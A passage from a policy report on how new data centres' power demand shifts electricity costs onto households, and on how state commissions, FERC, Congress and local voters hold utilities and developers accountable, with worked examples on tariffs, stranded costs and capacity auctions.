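3. It multiplies the cost that customers have not yet repaid, known as the rate base, by a rate of return that the commission allows. This money pays interest to lenders and profit to shareholders.
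4. The commission divides the total among classes of customer, such as households, shops and factories.
5. It converts each class's share into prices.

Suppose a utility has running costs of $1.85 billion, depreciation of $400 million and a rate base of $10 billion, on which the commission allows a 7.5% return. The return is $750 million, so customers owe $3 billion in total. If they buy 25 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 12 cents per kilowatt-hour.

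Dividing the total among customer classes takes judgement. Suppose $1 billion of the $3 billion pays for capacity that the utility needs only at the busiest times. Households use 40% of the year's electricity but 50% of the electricity used in the busiest hour, because they turn on their heating or cooling at the same time. If the commission divides the $1 billion by annual use, households pay $400 million. If it divides by peak demand, they pay $500 million. Data centres use electricity at a fairly steady rate day and night, so they tend to pay less under the peak method. Either method is defensible, and a commissioner can ask the utility to show the bills under both.

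Legislators in Ohio, Texas and several other states opened power generation to competition. Rate cases there mainly cover the wires, and customers pay for power plants through market prices.

### Why utilities like to build

A utility normally passes the cost of fuel and wages to customers without a mark-up, so its shareholders earn nothing on that spending. When the utility invests in a plant, they earn a return on the money every year until customers have repaid it.

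In *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962), the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson worked out how a limit on returns affects a firm's investment. Let *s* be the return the regulator allows, *r* the return investors need before they will lend or buy shares, and *K* the capital invested. When the regulator's limit holds profit down, the firm's surplus is (*s* − *r*) × *K*. If *s* is higher than *r*, the firm can increase the surplus only by investing more, so it may choose an expensive plant where a cheaper solution would do.

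For example, a utility builds a $1 billion plant, half of it with shareholders' money, and the commission allows a 10% return on that half. Shareholders receive $50 million in the first year. If 8% would have been enough to attract them, $10 million of that is surplus. If the utility had instead paid a few factories to use less power at peak hours, it would have earned no surplus.

The incentive disappears if the commission sets *s* equal to *r*, and a commission can refuse to let a utility charge for a plant that nobody needed. Economists who looked for the effect in utilities' accounts got mixed results. But the theory gives regulators a good reason to be careful with forecasts, because a utility that predicts a surge in data-centre demand is also making the case for its own investment. Jacobs (2026) writes in *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?*, a blog post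 for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, that utilities see data centres as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to increase sales, investment and profits.

### When the customer leaves early

Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion plant to serve one data centre and recovers the cost evenly over 30 years, or $33.3 million a year. The data centre pays this amount for 15 years and then closes. The utility has recovered $500 million, and the other $500 million is a stranded cost. If the commission lets the utility collect it from a million households, each pays $500.

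That figure leaves out the utility's return. If households take another 15 years to repay the $500 million and the utility earns 7.5% on the shrinking balance, they also pay about $300 million in returns, for a total of $800 each. They would pay less if the utility sold the plant's power to another buyer or the commission made shareholders absorb part of the loss. If the commission doesn't say in advance who would bear the loss, it encourages the utility to assume that customers will.

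The usual protection is a large-load tariff, a set of prices and contract terms for very big customers. One of the best known belongs to AEP Ohio, an electric utility that serves central Ohio and other parts of the state. It stopped signing up new data centres in March 2023, when it faced about 30,000 megawatts of potential new demand, according to the law firm Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*. The state's utilities commission approved the tariff in July 2025 and ordered AEP Ohio to start connecting data centres again.

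The main terms, as set out in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, apply to new data centres of 25 megawatts or more:

- **Minimum payment.** The customer pays for up to 85% of the capacity it signed for, whether or not it uses it. A data centre with a 200-megawatt contract pays for at least 170 megawatts even if it draws 20.
- **Length.** The first term lasts eight years plus a build-up period of up to four, so twelve at most.
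- **Leaving.** Five years after the build-up period, the customer can end the contract by paying three years of minimum charges. After the first term, three years' notice is enough.
- **Security.** A customer without both a strong credit rating and plenty of cash must provide a guarantee or collateral worth half the minimum charges for the whole term.

The old tariff had a 65% minimum, according to Vorys. AEP Ohio (2026) reissued the data-centre schedule on 28 August 2026, so the current sheets may differ from these terms.

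The tariff can be applied to the $1 billion plant to see what it would save. Let the plant cost *C* and last *N* years. The data centre leaves after *t* years and owes minimum charges for a further *m* years. The amount left for others is then

*C* × (1 − *t*/*N*) − 0.85 × (*C*/*N*) × *m*

With *C* at $1 billion and *N* at 30, each extra year of minimum charges brings in $28.3 million. The table is for a data centre that signed a twelve-year contract and paid its full share in every year it operated. It leaves out the return, as the $500 example did.

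| What the data centre does | Left for others without the clause | Left for others with the clause | Cost per household with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves after 6 years | $800 million | $630 million | $630 |
| Leaves after 15 years with no notice | $500 million | $415 million | $415 |
| Leaves after 15 years, having given three years' notice | $500 million | $500 million | $500 |
| Leaves after 15 years, under a 30-year contract with the same 85% minimum | $500 million | $75 million | $75 |

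The clause does nothing in the third case, because the data centre has met all its obligations. The length of the contract matters more than the 85% figure, which gets most of the attention. If a plant takes thirty years to pay off, a twelve-year contract cannot protect customers from the costs that remain after it ends. Legislators should therefore ask for both the length of the contract and the number of years over which customers will repay the equipment.

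AEP Ohio's customers face less risk than this because Ohio's utilities don't ordinarily build power plants for data centres. The settlement, as quoted in Power Magazine, focuses on "the retail impacts of major transmission investment". The risk is larger where the utility also builds the power plants, as Entergy is doing for Meta in Louisiana.

Protection before a project opens also matters, since many never do. AEP Ohio's customers must sign a letter promising to repay all the construction costs if they cancel the project or delay it by more than a year. That obligation ends when the project is complete.

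### The fight over the Ohio terms

AEP Ohio first asked for a minimum of at least 90% and contracts of at least ten years, according to S&P Global. Two coalitions then proposed rival settlements. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Sidecat (a Meta company) and a manufacturers' group signed one. AEP Ohio signed the other, along with the staff of the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), Walmart and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the official who represents households. The commission adopted the second settlement and said that it protected other customers from "cost-shifting risks of underused investments" (PUCO, 2025). In its order, quoted by EPRI, the commission found that data centres bring industry-wide risks "not present with other types of customers".

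The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which signed the competing deal, says in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the technology companies' proposal would have shifted more costs onto household bills. The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, takes the opposite view, arguing in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that the minimum charge, the long contract and the exit penalties could drive data centres to other states.

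Developers have still signed up so far, but for much less than they first asked for. More than 30 gigawatts of early interest became 13 gigawatts of formal requests and then 5,642 megawatts of signed agreements, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. In the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects. Some serious projects may also have gone elsewhere, and the totals don't distinguish them from speculative ones. But the drop supports a common complaint from defenders of data centres. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours the industry, argues in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) that figures based on connection requests overstate demand because developers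 file speculative and duplicate requests.

Some manufacturers claimed in February that AEP Ohio's lower forecast still overstated demand by at least 3.3 gigawatts, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*.

### What has happened to bills

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the power markets in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and the District of Columbia. It holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year. Every plant that wins receives the same price, and customers throughout the region pay it. The amount PJM buys depends on forecast demand, so a data centre included in the forecast can raise the price even if it never opens.

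An auction can move costs between customers. Suppose PJM needs 100,000 megawatts and the price is $50,000 per megawatt for the year, for a total of $5 billion. Data centres then add 5,000 megawatts of demand. Because plants are scarce, the price doubles to $100,000 and the total rises to $10.5 billion. The data centres pay $500 million, their exact share, but everybody else now pays $10 billion for the same electricity as before. To prevent this, data centres would have to bring new power plants with them, because a rule that makes them pay for the capacity they use does not stop the price from rising.

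PJM's independent market monitor re-runs the auctions without the data centres' demand and compares the totals. Citing the monitor's reports, Jacobs puts the added cost at as much as $9 billion a year, starting in summer 2025. This is the best available estimate of the effect in PJM, but it assumes the supply of power plants would have been the same. With lower demand, some owners would have closed plants or cancelled new ones, so the long-run difference is probably smaller.

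Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, seemed to find the opposite in 2025. They compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that average inflation-adjusted prices tended to fall where demand grew. A 10% rise in demand was associated with a fall of about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. They explained that when the grid has spare capacity, higher sales spread the fixed costs that customers share over more kilowatt-hours.

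The two results are compatible. For example, a utility with $2 billion of fixed costs and sales of 20 billion kilowatt-hours has an average fixed cost of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose data centres add 5 billion kilowatt-hours of sales. If serving them adds $300 million of fixed costs, the average falls to 9.2 cents. If it adds $800 million, the average rises to 11.2 cents. At $500 million, the average stays at 10 cents. Most of the growth that the Berkeley and Brattle researchers studied came before the shortage of power plants, while the market monitor was measuring the shortage.

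The average electricity price across all customers can also fall while household prices stay the same. Data centres usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households, so the average drops as data centres' share of sales grows. A utility that quotes this average should be asked for the average household price.

In the first seven months of 2026, household electricity prices rose about 13% from a year earlier in Virginia and Ohio but only 5.7% in Texas, according to the data company Cleanview (2026), which used federal figures. All three states have many data centres. Cleanview points to differences in supply. Between 2020 and 2025, the Texas grid added 60 gigawatts of power plants and retired 2, while PJM added 28 and retired 21. This fits the auction example, but comparing two regions can't establish the cause. Texas has no capacity auction like PJM's, and gas prices, storms and spending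 on local wires also affect bills.

Given these findings, a commissioner needs to know whether the area has spare capacity today and who pays if the data centre uses it up.

### State commissions

A forum, in Bovens's sense, needs information, the ability to ask questions, and a way to impose consequences. State commissions formally have all three, but information is often the weakest.

In 2024 Amazon's data-centre company asked the Ohio commission for a discount on its transmission charges. The public version of the application (Amazon Data Services, 2024) blacks out both the percentage discount and the size a site would have to reach to qualify. According to *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026), Alabama's main utility redacted every key term and number in the data-centre contracts it filed, and proposed that future contracts take effect after 45 days unless the commission objected.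 Pomerantz is a persistent critic of utilities, but the proposed rule is concerning regardless of his views, because a contract could take effect simply because the commission was too busy to object.

Joining a case is a stronger way to question a company, because a party can demand documents, call experts and cross-examine witnesses under oath. Even so, a party may not get all the information it wants. One Power, an energy company, joined an AEP Ohio case and objected to restrictions on the information it could obtain, but the Ohio Supreme Court rejected its challenge, according to Court News Ohio's *Court Rejects Challenge to AEP Ohio Electric Service Plan*. A household has neither the time nor the money to join a case, which is why an official consumer advocate with its own lawyers is important.

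A commission can reject a contract, change a tariff or refuse to let a utility recover a cost, but timing limits these powers. WCSM Radio's *Ohio Supreme Court Upholds PUCO Decision On Customer Charges* (2026) reports a claim that customers had overpaid $74.5 million for two coal plants that lost money in 2018 and 2019. The commission had allowed the charges, and the court upheld that decision in April 2026. Customers who want to contest a cost should do so before the commission approves it.

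In about ten states voters elect the commissioners and can vote them out, which directly answers Benn's fifth question. In November 2025, after a series of price rises, Georgia's voters replaced two Republican commissioners with the Democrats Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, who each won about 60% of the vote. They were the first Democrats to win a statewide race for state office there since 2006. On 19 December, before the winners took their seats, the old commission approved about 10 gigawatts of new power supply for Georgia Power, mainly to serve data centres.

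Georgia's voters could remove regulators, but the newcomers held only two of the five seats, and customers may be paying for the previous commission's last big decision for decades. A legislature could reduce this problem by barring a commission from approving major plants between an election and the day the winners take office. Electing regulators also has a drawback, because candidates need money and utilities have plenty of it, as the Arizona case showed.

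### The federal regulator

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power and the high-voltage lines that cross state borders. States decide what households pay, where data centres go and how to divide costs among retail customers. Data centres complicate this division because one site can need a high-voltage line that FERC regulates and still buy its power at a state-approved price.

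In October 2025 the energy secretary asked FERC to write a national rule for connecting large electricity users. The request drew more than 3,500 pages of public comments (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions*, 2026). FERC did not issue the rule. On 18 June 2026 it sent "show cause" orders to six regional grid operators, telling each to justify its rules for large users or propose better ones. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that this stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. The orders themselves changed no tariff (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). However, commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, *6 takeaways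 from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

All six operators had replied by 1 December, and Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the replies. They differ a good deal:

- **PJM** would let a data centre connect sooner if it can cut its use within five minutes of an order. A first failure would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service.
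- **The Southwest Power Pool**, which covers the central plains, would limit how much of a new connection's cost other customers share. The limit is $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is lower. If a 300-megawatt data centre needed $100 million of upgrades, customers across the region would share $25 million and the company would pay $75 million.
- **New England's operator** would require large users who want guaranteed service to bring new power supply.
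- **The Midcontinent operator** proposes standard contracts for recovering costs, financial security and a public dashboard.

These are proposals, and FERC has still to rule on them. Some of PJM's changes would start in March 2027.

FERC has shown that it will use its powers, but in October it used them to reject most of a PJM plan that would have made large new users secure matching power supply or be disconnected first in a shortage. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC rejected those parts because they intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. PJM kept a registry of large users, which gives it better information. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* quotes the commissioner David Rosner, who wants non-critical data centres cut off before ordinary customers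 but thinks that state regulators must set the order. A state legislator can therefore ask the state commission whether it has set one, because otherwise nobody has decided that hospitals should keep power ahead of data centres running chatbots.

PJM failed to buy enough capacity in its last two main auctions and planned to procure another 6.8 gigawatts from new power plants. FERC doubted that PJM's proposal would charge the customers who caused the shortage. The Department of Energy backed FERC and wanted PJM to divide the cost using up-to-date forecasts, according to Howland's *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (2026). With outdated forecasts, other utilities would pay part of the cost for a utility whose predicted data centres were never built. PJM put the purchase on hold and promised a revised plan by 29 October.

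Voters cannot remove FERC's commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. FERC's hearings are also harder for outsiders to follow than state rate cases. Members of Congress can question the commissioners on behalf of voters and outsiders, and state commissions can file as parties in FERC cases.

### Texas and Ireland

Most of Texas has its own grid, with few connections to other states, and FERC has little say over it. The state's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers users of 75 megawatts or more. A developer must pay at least $100,000 for the study of its connection and disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas. This gives the grid operator some of the information about alternative sites that companies prefer to keep private, but it doesn't cover sites in other states. Large users that connect after 2025 must also have equipment that lets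 the operator cut them off in an emergency, so Texas has settled by law a question that FERC left to the states in PJM's region. The governor appoints the Texas commissioners, so dissatisfied customers have to wait for the next election for governor.

Ireland has gone furthest in setting conditions for connecting data centres to the grid. Data centres used about 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had in effect stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) cites the policy the energy regulator adopted in 2025 as a response to the effects on the whole system. New data centres must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the demand they request, and make it available to the electricity market. They must also meet at least 80% of their annual use with new renewable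 power from within the country, though they have several years to do so.

The policy is easy to enforce because a company that refuses to comply does not get a connection. It does little about data centres that are already connected. It may also lead companies to build gas plants, which would protect the electricity supply but do some harm to the climate. London has no comparable rule, and Marciniak cites evidence that limited grid capacity has delayed housing in parts of the city where data centres compete for that capacity.

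### When the regulator serves the industry

A commission with full legal authority can still favour the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account, argues that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Bribery, as in the FirstEnergy case, is the crudest form of capture and probably the least common.

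Utilities have a much stronger incentive than individual households to take part in rate decisions. Suppose a decision would add $50 a year to the bills of a million households. The utility would gain $50 million and would willingly spend $2 million on lawyers and experts, but no household would spend even $100 to save $50. The commissioners therefore hear one side's evidence in detail, year after year, from people they come to know. Some of the commission's staff may also hope to work for the utility later, and the utility holds most of the data its case depends on.

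Data centres complicate this picture, because a utility and its biggest customers sometimes want different things. In Ohio the commission sided with the utility and the household advocate against four of the world's richest companies. The technology companies had evidently not captured the commission, but it may not have been independent of the utility, which got most of what it wanted. The utility and households could also disagree over the next power plant, which the data centre needs and the utility would profit from.

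A similar doubt applies to regional grid operators. Utilities and power producers are members of PJM and vote on many of its rules. The economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive argue that the six operators are neither independent nor disinterested on matters involving large users, according to Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* (2026). If they are right, FERC should not have asked the operators to write the rules. FERC must still approve what the operators write, and it has already turned PJM down once.

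Capture is hard to prove because a captured commission and a persuaded one can make the same decision. But a journalist can easily check some signs of it, such as how often and by how much the commission cut a utility's requests, whether it ever rejected a plant, and where its last ten commissioners went to work after leaving. She can also compare the household advocate's budget with what the utility spent on the same cases. Utilities often recover that spending from their customers.

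### What an off-grid plant escapes

Companies are building their own power stations partly because large data centres wait so long for a grid connection, though many of these projects will never open. Pomerantz cites waits of five to seven years. He also cites reports of a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered site that Amazon is developing in West Texas, and one of about 2 gigawatts that Microsoft is developing nearby with Chevron.

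Almost nothing this section has described applies to a site with no grid connection. It faces no rate case, no contract for a commission to reject, no minimum payment and no order to cut its use in an emergency. Its costs cannot raise other customers' bills, as Fisher and Lyons pointed out, but someone still has to enforce the pollution and planning rules. Pomerantz's starkest example is xAI's Colossus site near Memphis, where the company ran gas turbines without permits while it waited for a connection.

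US power sector emissions would rise by 20% to 33% if companies built every off-grid gas project that the research firm BloombergNEF is tracking, according to a Bloomberg report that Pomerantz cites. An off-grid gas plant may burn gas all day, without the wind, solar and nuclear power that runs alongside plants on the grid.

Pomerantz wants data centres to stay on the grid, with faster connections in return for terms that help other customers. He has a point that off-grid sites don't provide the benefit the Berkeley and Brattle researchers found, because they don't help pay for the wires. But households may be better off if a site that would need a lot of new equipment stays off the grid. This depends on the same break-even calculation as before.

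Sites that generate their own power but stay connected to the grid are the difficult cases. If a data centre uses 300 megawatts and generates 300 megawatts, its meter may show no grid use, but the grid must be ready to supply all 300 if the generator fails. If the company pays only for metered use, other customers pay for that readiness. PJM has proposed letting a site subtract at most 50 megawatts of its own generation from its grid use. AEP Ohio instead requires equipment that, when a site loses generation, immediately cuts its demand by at least the same amount. A regulator shown plans for an "off-grid" plant should ask whether it will have a grid connection of any size, including one for backup.

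### The pledge and the bills in Congress

On 4 March 2026 President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were among the companies that agreed to keep the cost of powering new data centres off household bills, according to Argus Media. According to a resolution printed in the Congressional Record (2026), signatories also promised to negotiate separate prices with utilities and states, and to pay for new plants and lines whether or not they use the electricity. The White House says that hundreds of utilities have joined.

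The promise to pay for unused power is useful because a commission can turn it into a contract term. The same four companies had opposed the Ohio settlement, which set an 85% minimum. A commissioner can now ask a signatory which clause of its contract carries out the pledge, how many years the clause lasts, and what the company paid last year for electricity it did not use. A company without such a clause has not yet kept its promise, and the pledge gives nobody the power to force it to.

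The US House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September 2026. Under the bill, data centres of 100 megawatts or more would pay for the plants and lines built for them and provide financial guarantees against cancellation, according to Hindustan Times' *US house passes Ratepayer Protection Act*.

The bill is weaker than it sounds because it amends the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, a 1978 law under which Congress can require state commissions to consider a standard without requiring them to adopt it. A state could hold a hearing, reject the standard and still comply with the law. Senator Martin Heinrich called the framework "basically a voluntary structure", according to ExecutiveGov's *House Passes Bill to Curb Data Center Energy Costs* (2026). The research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" what states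 were already doing, according to Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026). Even so, the data-centre lobby objected to late changes that a House committee had approved unanimously, according to Davidson's *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026).

A hearing is still worth something. A commission that has never examined its terms for large users would have to do so in public, and explain itself. Congress could go further in several ways:

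| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| American Affordability and Jobs Act | Ban utilities from shifting the cost of data centres' transmission and other infrastructure onto other customers |
| Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Force data centres to find independent power sources |
| Senator Van Hollen's Power for the People Act | Keep data centres' costs off household and small-business bills, but let them stay on the grid if they pay for the capacity they need |
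| Pay Your Own Way Act, an outline by the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group | Have FERC write a model tariff, and withhold federal grid money from states that don't adopt an equivalent |

MacCarthy and Klaus, writing for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argue that voluntary commitments are not enough. They worry that the shortage of computing capacity may be temporary and that utilities could be left with unused equipment if the AI boom ends, so they would require long commitments as well as full payment. The case of the $1 billion plant supports the same conclusion.

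According to MacCarthy and Klaus, the House's bill has stalled in the Senate. If the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. By then, voters may want more than the bill offers. In exit polls on 3 November, 76% of voters opposed new data centres in their own communities, according to MeriTalk (2026), and people in dozens of places voted on ballot measures about them.

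States can act without Congress. In May, Oklahoma's legislature unanimously sent its governor a bill on the costs of serving large users, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *OK Legislature Advances Data Center Ratepayer Protection Bill to Governor* (2026). Any state utility commission can also open a case on the terms it sets for large users. It can require a customer's contract to last until the equipment needed to serve that customer is paid off, or require the customer to pay the remaining cost if it leaves earlier.

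## What local communities can refuse

A state utility commission can make a data centre pay for its power line, but it seldom decides whether the data centre is built. Local officials mostly make that decision, and they control land use, some taxes and often water. Many of them have never dealt with a hyperscaler. According to Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026), developers had at least 1,500 data centres in progress in the United States in February 2026, and 39% of the planned sites were in counties with no existing data centre.

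### Six chances to say no

The table lists the points at which a town can refuse a project or set conditions on it, in the order they tend to come up in the United States. Rules differ by state, so it helps to ask the town clerk for the local deadlines first.

| Decision | What a town can demand | When the chance closes | What can undo a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | That the land keep its present use, or a cap on size and power | At the council's vote, or when the time for a petition or lawsuit runs out, often 30 days later | A court, if the refusal was arbitrary or state law protects the use; the state legislature |
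| Planning permission | Noise limits, distance from homes, generator-testing hours, money set aside for demolition | When officials approve the plans | An appeals board or court, if the plans met the written rules |
| Water and air permits | Caps on water use, emissions and generator hours, with monitoring | At the end of public comment, often 30 days, and then of any appeal | A tribunal or court, if the application met the legal standard |
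| Tax agreement | Full payment, or jobs and repayment clauses in return for a discount | When both sides sign | Usually nothing |
| Referendum | A public vote on a rezoning, an agreement or a general rule | At the petition deadline | A court or the state legislature |
| Recall | An early election for an official | Varies, and some states protect new officials for a time | The official may win |

Zoning is the strongest of these powers. A council acts as a lawmaker when it decides whether to rezone farmland for industry, so courts give it wide discretion. But if the zoning rules already allow data centres "by right", officials have to approve any plan that meets those rules. Loudoun County, Virginia, allowed data centres by right in some areas until March 2025, when its supervisors began requiring individual approval.

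A new rule also may not stop a project already under way, because a developer who has relied on an approval, for example by starting construction, may have a "vested right" to finish under the old rules. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), state law in many cases protects such projects from limits that voters adopt later.

A refusal can be expensive to defend. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4 to 1 against rezoning farmland for a data centre. The developer sued, arguing that the township had illegally excluded a lawful land use, and the township settled within weeks. Gradient Flow, an AI newsletter, argues that such a settlement, even when it includes money for schools and public services, suggests to people that a rich enough company can override a democratic decision. A board that expects a lawsuit should record reasons,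 such as traffic or noise, that are tied to its written rules, because a judge will look for them.

Residents can sue too. The Prince William Digital Gateway was a plan for up to 37 data centres beside a Civil War battlefield in Virginia. Opponents challenged the rezoning in time, and in August 2025 a judge voided it because the county had not properly advertised the hearing.

Refusing water to a data centre may change its design without stopping the project. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the site city water. The developer switched to a cooling system that uses much less water and continued the project outside the city limits. Many newer data centres recycle their cooling water, and Gradient Flow notes that some may use less than a nearby golf course. A town should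 therefore ask how much water the proposed data centre would use on its busiest day, and ignore the averages both sides quote.

Officials have less discretion over air permits, since the agency generally has to issue one if projected emissions are within legal limits, however unpopular the site is. Companies often agree to cap the hours their backup generators run to avoid the strictest federal review. Residents can ask to see the cap and the generator logs.

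A town has the most bargaining power over tax, because no company has a right to a local discount. Once a council signs a discount, later councils will usually have to honour it. But a town that turns the project away gives up the tax revenue. Gradient Flow reports that Microsoft was expected to pay about $19.6 million in property tax in 2026 in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, a village of around 28,000 people, or about $700 per resident.

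Voters can sometimes petition for a public vote on a project or for the recall of an official. In Janesville, Wisconsin, campaigners wanted a public vote on any project over $450 million at a former car-factory site, where a developer had proposed an $8 billion data centre. They needed signatures equal to 15% of the votes cast in the city in the last election for governor. The clerk certified 3,927 signatures, 12 more than required, according to Ballotpedia's *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative requiring approval* (2026). Recalling a city official in Wisconsin takes signatures equal to 25% of that vote, or about 6,500 in Janesville, and the official must have served for a year. Recall gives voters a way to remove a councillor, the subject of Benn's fifth question, but the contracts she signed stay in force.

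### Secrecy agreements

These deadlines run whether or not residents know who wants to build. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for asking officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Landowners will ask for a higher price if they know the buyer is Amazon, rivals can learn where a company is expanding, and a company comparing four towns doesn't want any of them to know about the others. Some companies may also hope to win approval before opponents organise. According to Gradient Flow, most of these agreements are probably habit, since companies use them for almost everything, but they have badly damaged trust.

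Non-disclosure agreements prevent communities from answering Benn's first question, because the people voting on a project cannot find out, or cannot say, how big it is. Project Blue is the clearest example. The supervisors of Pima County, which surrounds Tucson, said they voted without knowing who would use the site, how much power and water it would need, or what it would cost residents. A journalist identified the company as Amazon weeks after the approval, according to Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech Accountability Winning on Culture, Data Centers Black-boxed by NDAs*. The same campaign group cites the American Economic Liberties Project, another critic of the industry, which reported that at least 25 of 31 Virginia localities negotiating data-centre deals had signed non-disclosure agreements, and that some will last for decades.

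The commercial reasons for secrecy are temporary. Concern about land prices ends when the company has bought the land, and concern about rivals largely ends when it files its plans. A council could reasonably keep a buyer's name confidential during the purchase but refuse any secrecy after the application, including about power and water.

Legislators in Florida, Michigan and Minnesota have proposed banning or restricting these confidentiality agreements. In most places, though, the main limit is the state's general public-records law. A council usually can't avoid that law by promising confidentiality, although trade-secret exemptions may cover some of the figures. The signed agreement is often a public record, so a journalist can ask for a copy. MeriTalk reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, has proposed public registries of financial incentives and state rules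 for disclosing water use.

### The votes of 3 November 2026

On midterm election day, voters in ten states decided dozens of local questions about data centres and chose restrictions in all but one. National Law Review counts 41 measures, and Alex Lundry, a pollster who built a website to track the results, counts 47. The totals probably differ because some people count several questions on one ballot as a single measure. The sources agree that the one exception was Harwood, North Dakota.

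In February, the council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres, and residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings to a vote. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn every rezoning (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres outright, with 76% and 77% in favour (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*).

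Harwood's voters had a different kind of question. The measure would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved large industrial projects, and about 75% of 430 voters rejected it. Lundry found that this type of question did worst for the restricting side everywhere:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restricting side |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on a tax break (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |
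| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a particular project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on procedure that don't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

Lundry concludes that people vote against a data centre they can picture and are much less sure about a procedure. The results fit that conclusion, but there were only five measures, and local circumstances differed. Trish (2026), in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, notes that Harwood already had a project under way and that its leaders persuaded voters that restrictions would cost the city revenue. Procedures deserve more support than they got, because they give residents a forum for every later project. Sprigg Township, Ohio, had no say over a data centre planned at an old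 power plant until it adopted zoning, which passed by about 40 votes.

Many of these measures reached the ballot because opponents had organised, so the landslides don't show how an average town would vote. Voters rejected the data centre all 13 times that a "yes" meant allowing one, but elsewhere they voted yes to limits, so the results don't reflect a general habit of voting no.

Many of the limits apply only above 25 megawatts, including those in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). By Epoch's rule of thumb, that is enough to power about 18,000 H100 chips. Critics cited by National Law Review say the threshold is hard to measure and has no clear technical basis. The rule should at least say whether the threshold applies to each building or the whole site. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the limit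 by putting up three 24-megawatt buildings side by side.

### What the exit polls asked

In national surveys, NBC News found that 76% of respondents opposed a new data centre in their community, and CBS News found the same, with 62% of Republicans opposed. Opposition grows as the site gets closer. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, while 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town.

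The effect on the vote for Congress is much less certain. NBC asked how big a factor AI and data centres were, and 23% called them crucial and 33% major. Because the question combined the two subjects, the answers don't distinguish voters worried about losing their jobs to AI from those worried about a substation. The two are hard to separate anyway, since CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) notes that people who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose local data centres.

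An OpenAI-funded experiment by the pollster TrueDot.ai shows how much the wording matters. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, only 33% reported an influence. A politician who cites NBC's 56% as the share of voters who chose a candidate because of data centres is overstating the result.

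The reasons people give also depend on how they are asked. TrueDot's respondents named higher electricity bills as their main worry, and Lundry calls the vote an affordability election. But when survey researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and only 10% mentioned utility costs, they report in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026). Another TrueDot result is more relevant to accountability. When asked what affected their vote, 28% chose "politicians aren't listening", more than the 23% who chose the data centres themselves.

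### Moratoriums

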